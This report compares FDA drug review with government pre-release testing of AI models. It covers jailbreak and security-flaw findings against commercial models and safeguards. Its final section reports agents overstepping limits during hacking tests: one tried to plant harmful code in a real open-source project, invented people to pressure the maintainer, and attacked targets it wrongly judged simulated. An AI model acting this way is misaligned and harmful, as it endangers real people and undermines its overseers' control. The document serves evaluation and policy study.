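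Only AveXis had the cage cards, which would have exposed the problem. But before the application, FDA reviewers had noticed that the mouse results varied a great deal and had asked for a different potency test. AveXis developed one, and it replaced the mouse test about a year before approval. The reviewers' request limited the damage from the falsified data, although they had not suspected falsification.

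### What inspectors and insiders add

Inspectors can check the original records, but they visit only a small fraction of the sites. The Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) gives FDA officials' figures for 37 new drugs approved in 1997. Inspectors had visited 180 American sites for these applications, about five per drug, and had found major violations at three. A visit to an American site took about 70 hours of staff time, including preparation and the report.

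With so few visits, whether the FDA inspects a dishonest site depends partly on luck. One of the officials described a large cancer trial in which one of 157 sites had falsified data. The falsification was discovered only after the agency had approved the drug's new use. Five visits chosen at random would have had about a 3% chance of including that site. The FDA does much better than random when the dishonest site is also a large one, because it tends to choose sites that contribute many patients or strongly affect the result.

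The FDA then audited 41 of the 157 sites. Even with the data removed from every site where auditors found a discrepancy, the results still showed that the drug worked. The agency also calculated that the benefit would remain statistically significant unless it discarded all 15 of the most influential sites. So one dishonest site in a large trial often does little harm to the main result, and missing it matters less than the 3% figure suggests. Fraud at the top of a company or in its central laboratory could be worse because it can affect the data from every site.

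Sponsors could tell the FDA far more than they do. The same officials examined six serious cases of misconduct by researchers. Adequate monitoring should have detected most of the violations, but no sponsor had reported any of the six to the agency. Sponsors left out the bad data without reporting the misconduct, as the rules then allowed. One of the researchers had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors, so a warning from one company could have protected many other trials.

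Employees and contractors often learn about problems first, and they can tell an inspector where to look. At AveXis, investigators spent thousands of hours checking a specific allegation about a specific test, which nobody would have done in a routine inspection. But the information has to reach the regulator. Cisneros called an ethics board, which did nothing, and the AveXis employee reported to the company, which kept the allegation from the FDA until after approval. AveXis has since promised to pass on any such credible allegation within five business days.

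People who reanalyse a trial may never learn of problems that inspectors found. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Seife (2015) identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found serious violations at one or more sites. In 22 of them, the agency had cited researchers for false information. The 57 trials produced 78 journal articles, only three of which mentioned the violations. Journals published 59 of the 78 at least six months after the inspection, so the authors generally had time to mention the violations.

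Seife's sample was not representative. The FDA's documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the agency had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101. Some authors may also have removed the bad data without explaining why. Still, his examples include serious problems. In RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, eight of 16 inspections ended in the FDA's worst rating, and the agency judged the whole study unreliable. The article on the trial's results did not mention this.

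A trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, shows why an outside analyst would want to know what inspectors found. One site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's data, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant. FDA inspectors also suspected 23 other Chinese sites, and when analysts removed all 24, the result became significant again. The benefit may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the journals. An academic who reanalysed the full data set without the inspection reports would have had no reason to try either calculation.

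### ROCKET AF: a faulty meter

A trial can also record false numbers without fraud. The ROCKET AF trial compared rivaroxaban (Xarelto) with the older drug warfarin in more than 14,000 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots and strokes. The FDA relied mainly on this trial when it approved rivaroxaban for these patients in 2011.

The right dose of warfarin varies, so doctors regularly measure how slowly a patient's blood clots, on a scale called the INR, and adjust the dose. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little leaves the patient at risk of clots. The sponsor bought more than 3,000 portable INR meters, which the trial's sites used to avoid revealing which drug a patient was taking.

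In December 2014 a recall notice warned that the meter could read too low in patients with certain conditions, such as an abnormal proportion of red cells in the blood. The BMJ's *Data on trial of anticoagulant is to be reanalyzed* drew wide attention to the connection with ROCKET AF. A doctor who sees a falsely low reading may give more warfarin than the patient needs. If this happened often, patients in the warfarin group would have bled more than they should have, and rivaroxaban would have looked safer by comparison. Extra warfarin also prevents clots, so the same error could have made rivaroxaban look less effective at preventing strokes.

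A reviewer who had only the meter's readings could not have found the error by analysing them more carefully, because an INR of 2.5 in the data file looks the same whether the true value was 2.5 or 3.5. The reviewer needed a second measurement of the same blood, and one existed. The letter *Point-of-Care Warfarin Monitoring in the ROCKET AF Trial* explains that the trial had collected samples for a central laboratory at weeks 12 and 24. The sponsors could therefore have compared the two measurements at any time.

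The meter's manufacturer had also received thousands of complaints before it withdrew the meter in 2016, according to a pathologist quoted in Lusky (2017). But complaints about a medical device go to a different part of the FDA from the one that reviews drugs. The trial's investigators said they learned of the fault only in October 2015, according to the heart-medicine news site TCTMD. The European Medicines Agency asked rivaroxaban's European seller, Bayer, why it had heard about the problem more than nine months after the American recall.

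Healio's *Efficacy, safety outcomes in ROCKET AF unaffected by device malfunction* (2016) reports that the trial team reanalysed the results and concluded that the meter had not affected them. The team had an obvious interest in that answer, so the FDA's analysis is more persuasive. The FDA (2016) reached the same conclusion in October, five years after approval. Reanalysis answered the question, but only after someone outside the review had given the analysts a reason to ask it. If the error had been large, doctors would have spent those five years prescribing based on a misleading comparison.

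### VIGOR: no placebo group

Rofecoxib, sold by Merck as Vioxx, was a painkiller of the same type as celecoxib. The VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks.

In the article on the VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, 17 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, and the risk was 4.25 times that on naproxen. Rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them, since it makes blood platelets less likely to clump, as aspirin does. BTW Media points out that VIGOR's design could not distinguish between these explanations. A placebo group would have shown the difference.

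A reviewer could calculate how protective naproxen would have to be to explain a ratio of 4.25 by itself. It would have to prevent 1 − 1/4.25, or about 76%, of heart attacks, which is unlikely for a painkiller. But the number of heart attacks was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.4 to 17.4. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would need to prevent only about 29%, so the trial could not rule out this reassuring explanation.

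The article also left out heart attacks in three more patients on rofecoxib. Including them raises the ratio to 5.0. Merck replied that they had happened after a cut-off date it had set in advance, but according to the medical journal CMAJ, a company memo from July 2000 indicated that at least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. In their 2005 *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the journal that had published the trial, complained that the data they received had left out all three. A cut-off date fixed in advance normally protects against picking favourable results, but in VIGOR the count of heart attacks stopped about a month before the count of stomach problems, which favoured rofecoxib.

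The FDA had the three extra cases and made them public in 2001. Reanalysis therefore worked as well as it could here, but the agency still did not know whether rofecoxib was dangerous. Finding out took another trial, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo in people who had had growths in the bowel. It found more heart attacks and strokes among those taking rofecoxib, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, nearly four years after the VIGOR article.

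Combining the trials might have revealed the danger sooner. By the end of 2000, the randomised trials of rofecoxib had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the heart attack risk was about 2.3 times as high on rofecoxib as on the comparison treatments. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.2 to 4.3, and a large share of the cases came from VIGOR itself. But the excess did not seem to depend on whether the comparison was naproxen, which counts against the idea that naproxen was responsible for the difference. Merck was in the best position to combine these results, and the FDA could probably have done much of the work from its own files.

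### Harms that are too rare or too late for a trial

Sometimes nobody has the missing information when a drug is approved. Most clinical trials have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Drug Discovery and Development. If a drug seriously harms one patient in N, and n patients take it in a trial, the chance that the trial includes at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for trials in which 1,000, 3,000 or 12,000 patients take the drug. The last is roughly the number who took telithromycin in Study 3014, assuming half the patients did.

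| Patients harmed | 1,000 on the drug | 3,000 on the drug | 12,000 on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 22% | 53% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 3% | 11% |

These figures overstate what the trials can detect, because one case is rarely enough to reveal a harm. A doctor might find a single case of a very unusual disease suspicious, but heart attacks also happen to people who don't take the drug. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack during a trial from 1% to 2%. With 500 patients in each group, the reviewer would expect about ten heart attacks on the drug and five on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reanalysis also can't reveal a harm that first appears after two years if the trial lasted six months.

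Nicholas Downing and his colleagues measured how often such problems emerge later. They followed the 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), 32% of them had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest kind) or a safety announcement. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

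Probably only some of the 32% reflects poor review. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had more events than others, as did drugs that it approved on preliminary evidence. But even the most careful reviewer could not have seen many of the harms. One of the three withdrawn drugs, Raptiva, increased the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection. Evidence of such a harm accumulates only as thousands of patients take the drug, and at first it is scattered among their doctors. A new warning may even be a sign that the FDA's monitoring works. Downing cautioned that the analysis could not show whether the agency was finding the right number of problems (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

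The rate also depends on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on preliminary evidence between 2011 and 2020, and 69% of them had a later safety action. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing did not count. Boxed warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%.

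At most 32% of the drugs, therefore, had a safety problem that reviewers overlooked and that later led to one of Downing's three kinds of event. The true share must be lower, perhaps much lower, because it excludes harms that the trials could not have shown. This upper bound does not cover harms that nobody has yet connected to a drug, or drugs that are safe but do not work.

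## Which lessons from drug review carry over to AI testing?

The FDA mostly rechecks a sponsor's data, while CAISI and UK AISI mostly run new tests and seldom see the developer's raw results. Each method exposes errors the other would probably miss.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Twelve produce dangerous instructions, but the developer judges ten of the answers too vague to matter and reports a success rate of 0.2% instead of 1.2%. A reviewer with the transcripts can read the twelve answers and decide whether the developer was right. A government tester without the transcripts might make 100 attempts of the same kind. Even if the true rate is 1.2%, the tester has a 30% chance of seeing no successes, and a single success would be reasonably consistent with either rate.

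But reviewers can't learn from the transcripts about a kind of attack that the developer never tried, and a new tester might find one on the first day. A new test also works when the developer's records are false, the situation in which reanalysis of drug trials did worst.

### Five kinds of error

The table pairs each error from the drug cases with its nearest equivalent in AI. The last column describes what American and British government testers could do under the voluntary arrangements of late 2026.

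| Error in drug review | Equivalent in AI | Check that would find it | Do government testers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | The developer runs many tests and publishes the flattering ones | A full log of test runs, compared with a plan written beforehand | Mostly no |
| False source data | Someone alters scores, or tests a different version from the one on sale | Inspection of the original logs, or a new test if the falsehood is large | New tests only |
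| Faulty instrument | An automatic grader marks dangerous answers as safe, or poor software makes the model look weak | A second measurement with different tools | Yes, for the risks they test |
| Weak design | The test is too easy, or lacks a comparison with people working without the model | Review of the plan before the test, or a better test | Partly: they can run their own tests but cannot make the developer change its tests |
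| Rare or late harm | A jailbreak works once in 100,000 attempts, or users find a new way to misuse the model | Monitoring and incident reports after release | Partly: they can retest released models but rely on developers for most reports |

Government AI testers have the most to learn from the FDA about dealing with selective reporting. The agency could put celecoxib's six-month results in context because it had the results for the whole trial. An AI developer could easily give the government its test logs, since it would not have to run anything again.

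AI testers are better placed than drug reviewers to find a faulty instrument. In ROCKET AF, nobody could have discovered the error from the meter's readings alone, but a government can measure an AI model again with its own tools. But the two measurements may share a fault. In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. If so, the developer and the government could get the same falsely reassuring result.

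### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI model can change after its review, whereas a tablet on sale contains the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trial. The model's developer or a customer may fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or add software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the risk, and that it is hard to say when a modified model becomes a new product that needs another review. Evidence from use is also harder to combine for AI models. The FDA can add up side effects in thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about the next.

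AI testing also lacks an agreed endpoint. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, says that a drug regulator judges whether a drug works by a measure it has agreed on with the drug's sponsor. Makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims that specific. The White House has not published its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether officials set the standard for a dangerous result before or after seeing the scores.

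Testers have good reason to keep some questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But the protocol could be useful without being public. The tester could write down the tests and thresholds in advance and give a dated copy to someone outside the agency, so that neither side could quietly change the standard later.

A bigger difference is that some people deliberately try to make AI models fail. A drug damages the liver in some share of patients, and a trial can estimate that share because nobody is trying to increase it. People who want to misuse an AI model keep looking for an input that works. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, someone who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. They can then reuse the method or post it online. A tester therefore needs to find out how much skill and time a determined attacker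 would need, and the average failure rate is a poor measure of that.

Some harms are hard to test for because nobody has thought of them. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which experts try to make an AI system fail, with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug reviewers can also miss a new kind of harm, but they have decades of data on the common ones, such as liver and heart damage.

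Most AI tests are cheaper and faster to repeat than drug trials. A tester can run the same test thousands of times, then change one condition and run it again the next day. Some studies are still slow, such as those that compare how well people do a laboratory task with and without a model's help. But a government tester with good access can do much of the work without relying on the developer's data as heavily as the FDA relies on a drug sponsor's.

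### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The main argument for copying the FDA is that companies share evidence when they can't sell a product without doing so. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper based partly on interviews with 20 experts, compares large general-purpose models with the riskiest class of medical devices. The institute recommends that developers be required to show that a model is safe before it can be approved for release. The process would include outside audits, and developers would have to tell the regulator about large training runs in advance. The institute accepts that the cost could favour big companies, and that a regulator might depend too much on the industry for expertise.

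The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits specific applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can list everything such a model might do. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require the model itself to pass review, because its risks can spread to every product built on it. Reviewing the model seems better for hacking and weapons risks, because a criminal who uses a model directly will not submit anything for review.

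AI Now's more useful point for government testing is that the FDA made drug companies do research and document it to enter the market, and over time everyone learned more about how drugs work. AI Now also argues that a regulator has most influence before a product goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures that support this. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

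Carpenter and Ezell examine what an FDA for AI would require. They define approval regulation as requiring a company to test its product, then using the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The tests inform the regulator's decision, and the power to refuse approval leads to more testing, because a regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have collected for itself. Drug companies also earn more from their newest drugs than from older ones, so they have good reason not to mislead the agency that will judge their next drug.

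This works for drugs, they argue, because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, and can usually see when a trial takes place. The regulator also has a fair idea of what might go wrong, and the trials are often large enough to estimate how likely it is. An AI regulator might see only some of a developer's tests, or see them all and still miss a danger they didn't cover. It might approve a model that someone later modifies, or never learn about a model built in secret or abroad. Developers may not even document their internal tests in detail, so asking for the logs would not always be enough. Banks are much easier to watch. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

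Carpenter and Ezell's greatest doubts are about enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers have had two more years of practice since the paper appeared, but they still have no accepted way to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for AI. From 1906, American law let the government remove unsafe drugs from sale, but it did not require review before sale until 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people. AI regulation could also develop through trial and error, although they see a danger in this because the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

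Most of these doubts apply more strongly to a veto than to testing. A government can learn that a model is good at hacking without deciding exactly what score should keep it off the market. But without a veto, the government has less leverage to get information. If testing is voluntary, it receives only what the developer is willing to share. Searle, by contrast, sent the FDA results that weakened its case because it could not get the label it wanted without submitting the full study.

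The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI, which it expects to lead to regulatory capture (an agency serving the industry it oversees), political favouritism and legal uncertainty. After the government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Cato argued that the supposedly voluntary American process had become "a licensing system in disguise". Cato considered this worse than the FDA, which must give technical reasons and follow an established procedure.

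Cato's complaint about secrecy is persuasive. A developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that large companies benefit because they have read the framework, while few open-source developers saw it in advance. Cato also predicts that companies that refuse testing will face retaliation, but this has less support. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model before the restrictions. The case suggests that cooperating may not protect a developer, but it doesn't show what happens to one that refuses.

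Congress has considered giving the process a legal basis. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not decided who would run the safety tests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a separate proposal from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Londono (2026) responded for Cato in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could help, but only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws.

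### What a government can bring

A developer may want to stop its model from helping with nuclear weapons, but its staff may not know which details are dangerous, and the officials who know usually can't tell them. The government can avoid this problem by testing the model itself. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

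The NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which Anthropic used to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate and that the developers validated it on more than 300 invented prompts. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught almost 95% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

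The test was too small to show how many false alarms the classifier would raise in real use. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 37% chance of flagging none of them. Still, this is a good example of a government supplying knowledge that a developer could not easily have produced alone. That knowledge stayed useful after the tests ended, because Anthropic could apply the classifier to real conversations and offer the method to other companies.

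Anthropic also says governments have special expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). CAISI can draw on this expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose national security experts from several agencies give it regular feedback, according to NIST. The government's advantage is probably smaller in cybersecurity than in nuclear weapons, because private security companies investigate many attacks themselves.

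A government can also give the same test to rival companies' models, which makes their scores comparable. When developers run their own tests, they choose the questions, software and number of attempts, so a score of 60% from one company may be more impressive than 70% from another. A shared test can also show how much danger a new model adds. If a rival's model already gives users the same dangerous help, delaying the new one prevents little harm. The AI Security Institute describes its work with developers as partly a way for governments to understand AI's risks, which is useful even when no developer changes its model.

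The FDA has a similar advantage when it compares blood samples across sponsors' studies. An AI tester who breaks one company's safeguards can try the same method on competitors' models. It is less clear what the tester may tell those competitors. The executive order makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", according to the Federal Register, and these could keep a warning from reaching a company that needs it.

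Finally, government testers do not lose money if a model's release is late. But they may have other interests. CAISI, for example, has a duty to protect American companies from foreign regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also warns that, under the executive order, the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert checks either decision.

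The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This step would take time, though, and the order asks developers for at most 30 days.

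## What have government testers found in AI models before release?

The public record of AI testing consists of a few reports by the American and British institutes, some posts by developers, the developers' system cards and a little journalism. There is no archive like the FDA's reviews of new drugs, many of which outsiders can read.

Government testing has had four kinds of outcome. Testers may find a new flaw, which the developer then fixes. They may judge a risk to be higher or lower than the developer did. They may confirm what the developer already knew. In the remaining cases, nobody publishes the result. The table sorts the best-documented cases by outcome. Several of these tests ran partly or wholly after release.

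| Model or product | Government tester | When | What the developer did | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US and UK institutes | Before release in October 2024 | No change reported | Confirmation |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | Before release in December 2024 | No change reported | Confirmation |
| ChatGPT Agent (security) | CAISI | July 2025, mainly after release | Fixed two flaws within a business day | New flaws, fixed |
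| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (biological safeguards) | UK AISI | May to August 2025 | Changed the product, its enforcement and its filters | New flaws, fixed |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (filters) | CAISI and UK AISI | Before and after release in 2025 | Patched flaws and redesigned a safeguard | New flaws, fixed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | April 2026 | Had already decided against general release | Confirmation |
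| GPT-5.5 (safeguards) | UK AISI | Spring 2026 | Received the findings | New flaw |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | July 2026, after release | Tightened its controls on testing | Possibly a changed risk estimate |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None in Britain | Released September 2026 | Declined to give UK AISI access | Nothing published |

### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, jointly tested two models. Anthropic gave them an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI gave them o1, each for a limited period before release. The testers set the models questions and computer tasks, then compared their scores with those of earlier models.

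The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as good at hacking as the earlier models it was compared with. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that it solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), while the best of the earlier models solved 14 (35%). It did slightly better on UK AISI's own tasks, solving 36% at the "apprentice" level against 29%. NIST warned that small differences might be within the margin of error.

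The results for o1 were also mixed. It solved 18 of the 40 American challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved, but it did worse than the best earlier model on the British apprentice tasks (36% against 46%). Even good tests can underestimate a model if the government receives an unfinished version. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around these faults, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* cautions that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

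The most worrying result was that American and British testers both got past Sonnet's safeguards. Most of the public jailbreaks the American testers tried worked. The British testers added some of their own and also succeeded routinely. But the institutes noted that other models had the same weakness. Anthropic could easily have tried the public jailbreaks itself, and NIST reported no change to the model as a result of the tests.

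Both tests mainly confirmed for the two governments that the new models were not much more dangerous than the ones people could already use, which is useful to know even if it changes nothing. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models, so the public record of the biology testing is incomplete. The developers received the findings before release, but the public did not see any until four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

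### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The best evidence that government testers find new flaws comes from two posts that the developers published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out computer tasks for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but they then combined the flaws with a different kind of attack. The combined attack worked about half the time.

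CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it seems to have found the flaws while testing the released product. OpenAI might not have found them on its own, since it had not done so before release and the attack required skill in both ordinary hacking and AI. But the product had been out for only a few weeks at most, and OpenAI's staff or an outside researcher might have found the flaws later. In that case, CAISI shortened the time in which a criminal could have found them first, though nobody knows by how much.

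From May to August 2025, UK AISI staff attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they tried again. The two organizations met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters.

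OpenAI gave the testers help that no criminal would get: versions of its models with some safeguards removed, its internal rules on biology, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI said some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access, so the work prevented fewer attacks than the number of flaws suggests. By the end, UK AISI thought that the safeguards were much stronger and that anyone developing a new universal jailbreak would probably trigger enough warnings to get banned.

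OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of work, some of it by other outside testers. The company did not say how many of UK AISI's findings this testing had also found. But it made changes in response to several of UK AISI's reports, so at least some of them probably contained new information.

The evidence that government testing added something is stronger for Anthropic. Both institutes attacked several versions of its classifiers, the filters meant to detect jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards, because a patch would have blocked only that jailbreak, not similar ones. Anthropic had given the testers a record of the weaknesses it already knew about, so they were less likely to report those.

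Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws, and some of them might eventually have found the same jailbreaks. In its experience, these programmes produce many varied reports, but specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require detailed knowledge of the system.

These are the companies' own accounts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* calls the flaws "previously undiscovered", but it relies on what the companies said. The governments published little of their own. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to the two posts, and NIST (2025) does the same. A company has good reason to describe a flaw it has fixed, since the story makes both it and the government look competent, but less reason to describe one it could not fix or chose to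 leave alone.

The posts do not cover everything, either. UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biological testing with the two companies had revealed dozens of weaknesses.

### Trends across more than 30 models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 advanced models. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The table shows some of the main trends.

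| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Simplified tasks related to self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

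In 2025 UK AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level hacking task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience. In biology, the institute compared two groups of people without scientific training, one using AI and the other using only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

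The institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The jailbreak times are the closest thing in the public record to a measure of whether safeguards are improving. They rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as progress "between model generations", but it compares only two systems, which UK AISI did not name. If they came from different companies, that may explain some of the gap. UK AISI found such differences even among very recent systems, some of which could be broken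 with basic jailbreaks while others took experts many hours.

The first system took only 10 minutes because a jailbreak that was already public worked on it, while the testers had to invent a new one for the second. Both times are for biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily than most other areas. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks.

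A developer should by now expect the institute to break its safeguards. The developer can still learn which jailbreak to block and how long it took to find. But readers can't use the institute's combined figures to check any one developer's claims, because the institute reports trends and does not compare companies.

Later tests fit the pattern. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI had probably tested its safeguards on similar requests, so the jailbreak was probably new to it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, perhaps in the same test. The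 earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the shorter time does not mean that safeguards had become weaker.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and published its results six days after the announcement.

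The institute gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

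UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. The model also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. However, its results were still improving when it reached the limit on computing, so an attacker who could afford more computing might get more out of it.

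Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the rise from three successes to six on the company network. But no model had finished the industrial simulation before, and anyone who relied on the April results would have thought Mythos couldn't finish it.

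Anthropic probably learned little from the British test. By the day of the announcement, it had already decided against general release because of the model's capabilities. UK AISI's result confirmed those capabilities but came too late to influence the decision.

The institute's testing was more useful to everyone else. As the research group Epoch AI notes, sceptics had suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating, and a company that sells AI models has a reason to advertise how powerful they are, which the institute does not. The institute had also given other models the same simulated attack, and GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish it. Governments and security teams could then see that the danger was not confined to one company's model, which they could not have learned from Anthropic's tests alone.

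### The newest models

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models when it found by accident that they were taking unauthorised actions. The tests ran with internet access turned on and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people who urged the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

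GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access, and UK AISI considered this a possible cause, so the test may have been partly at fault.

The institute then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

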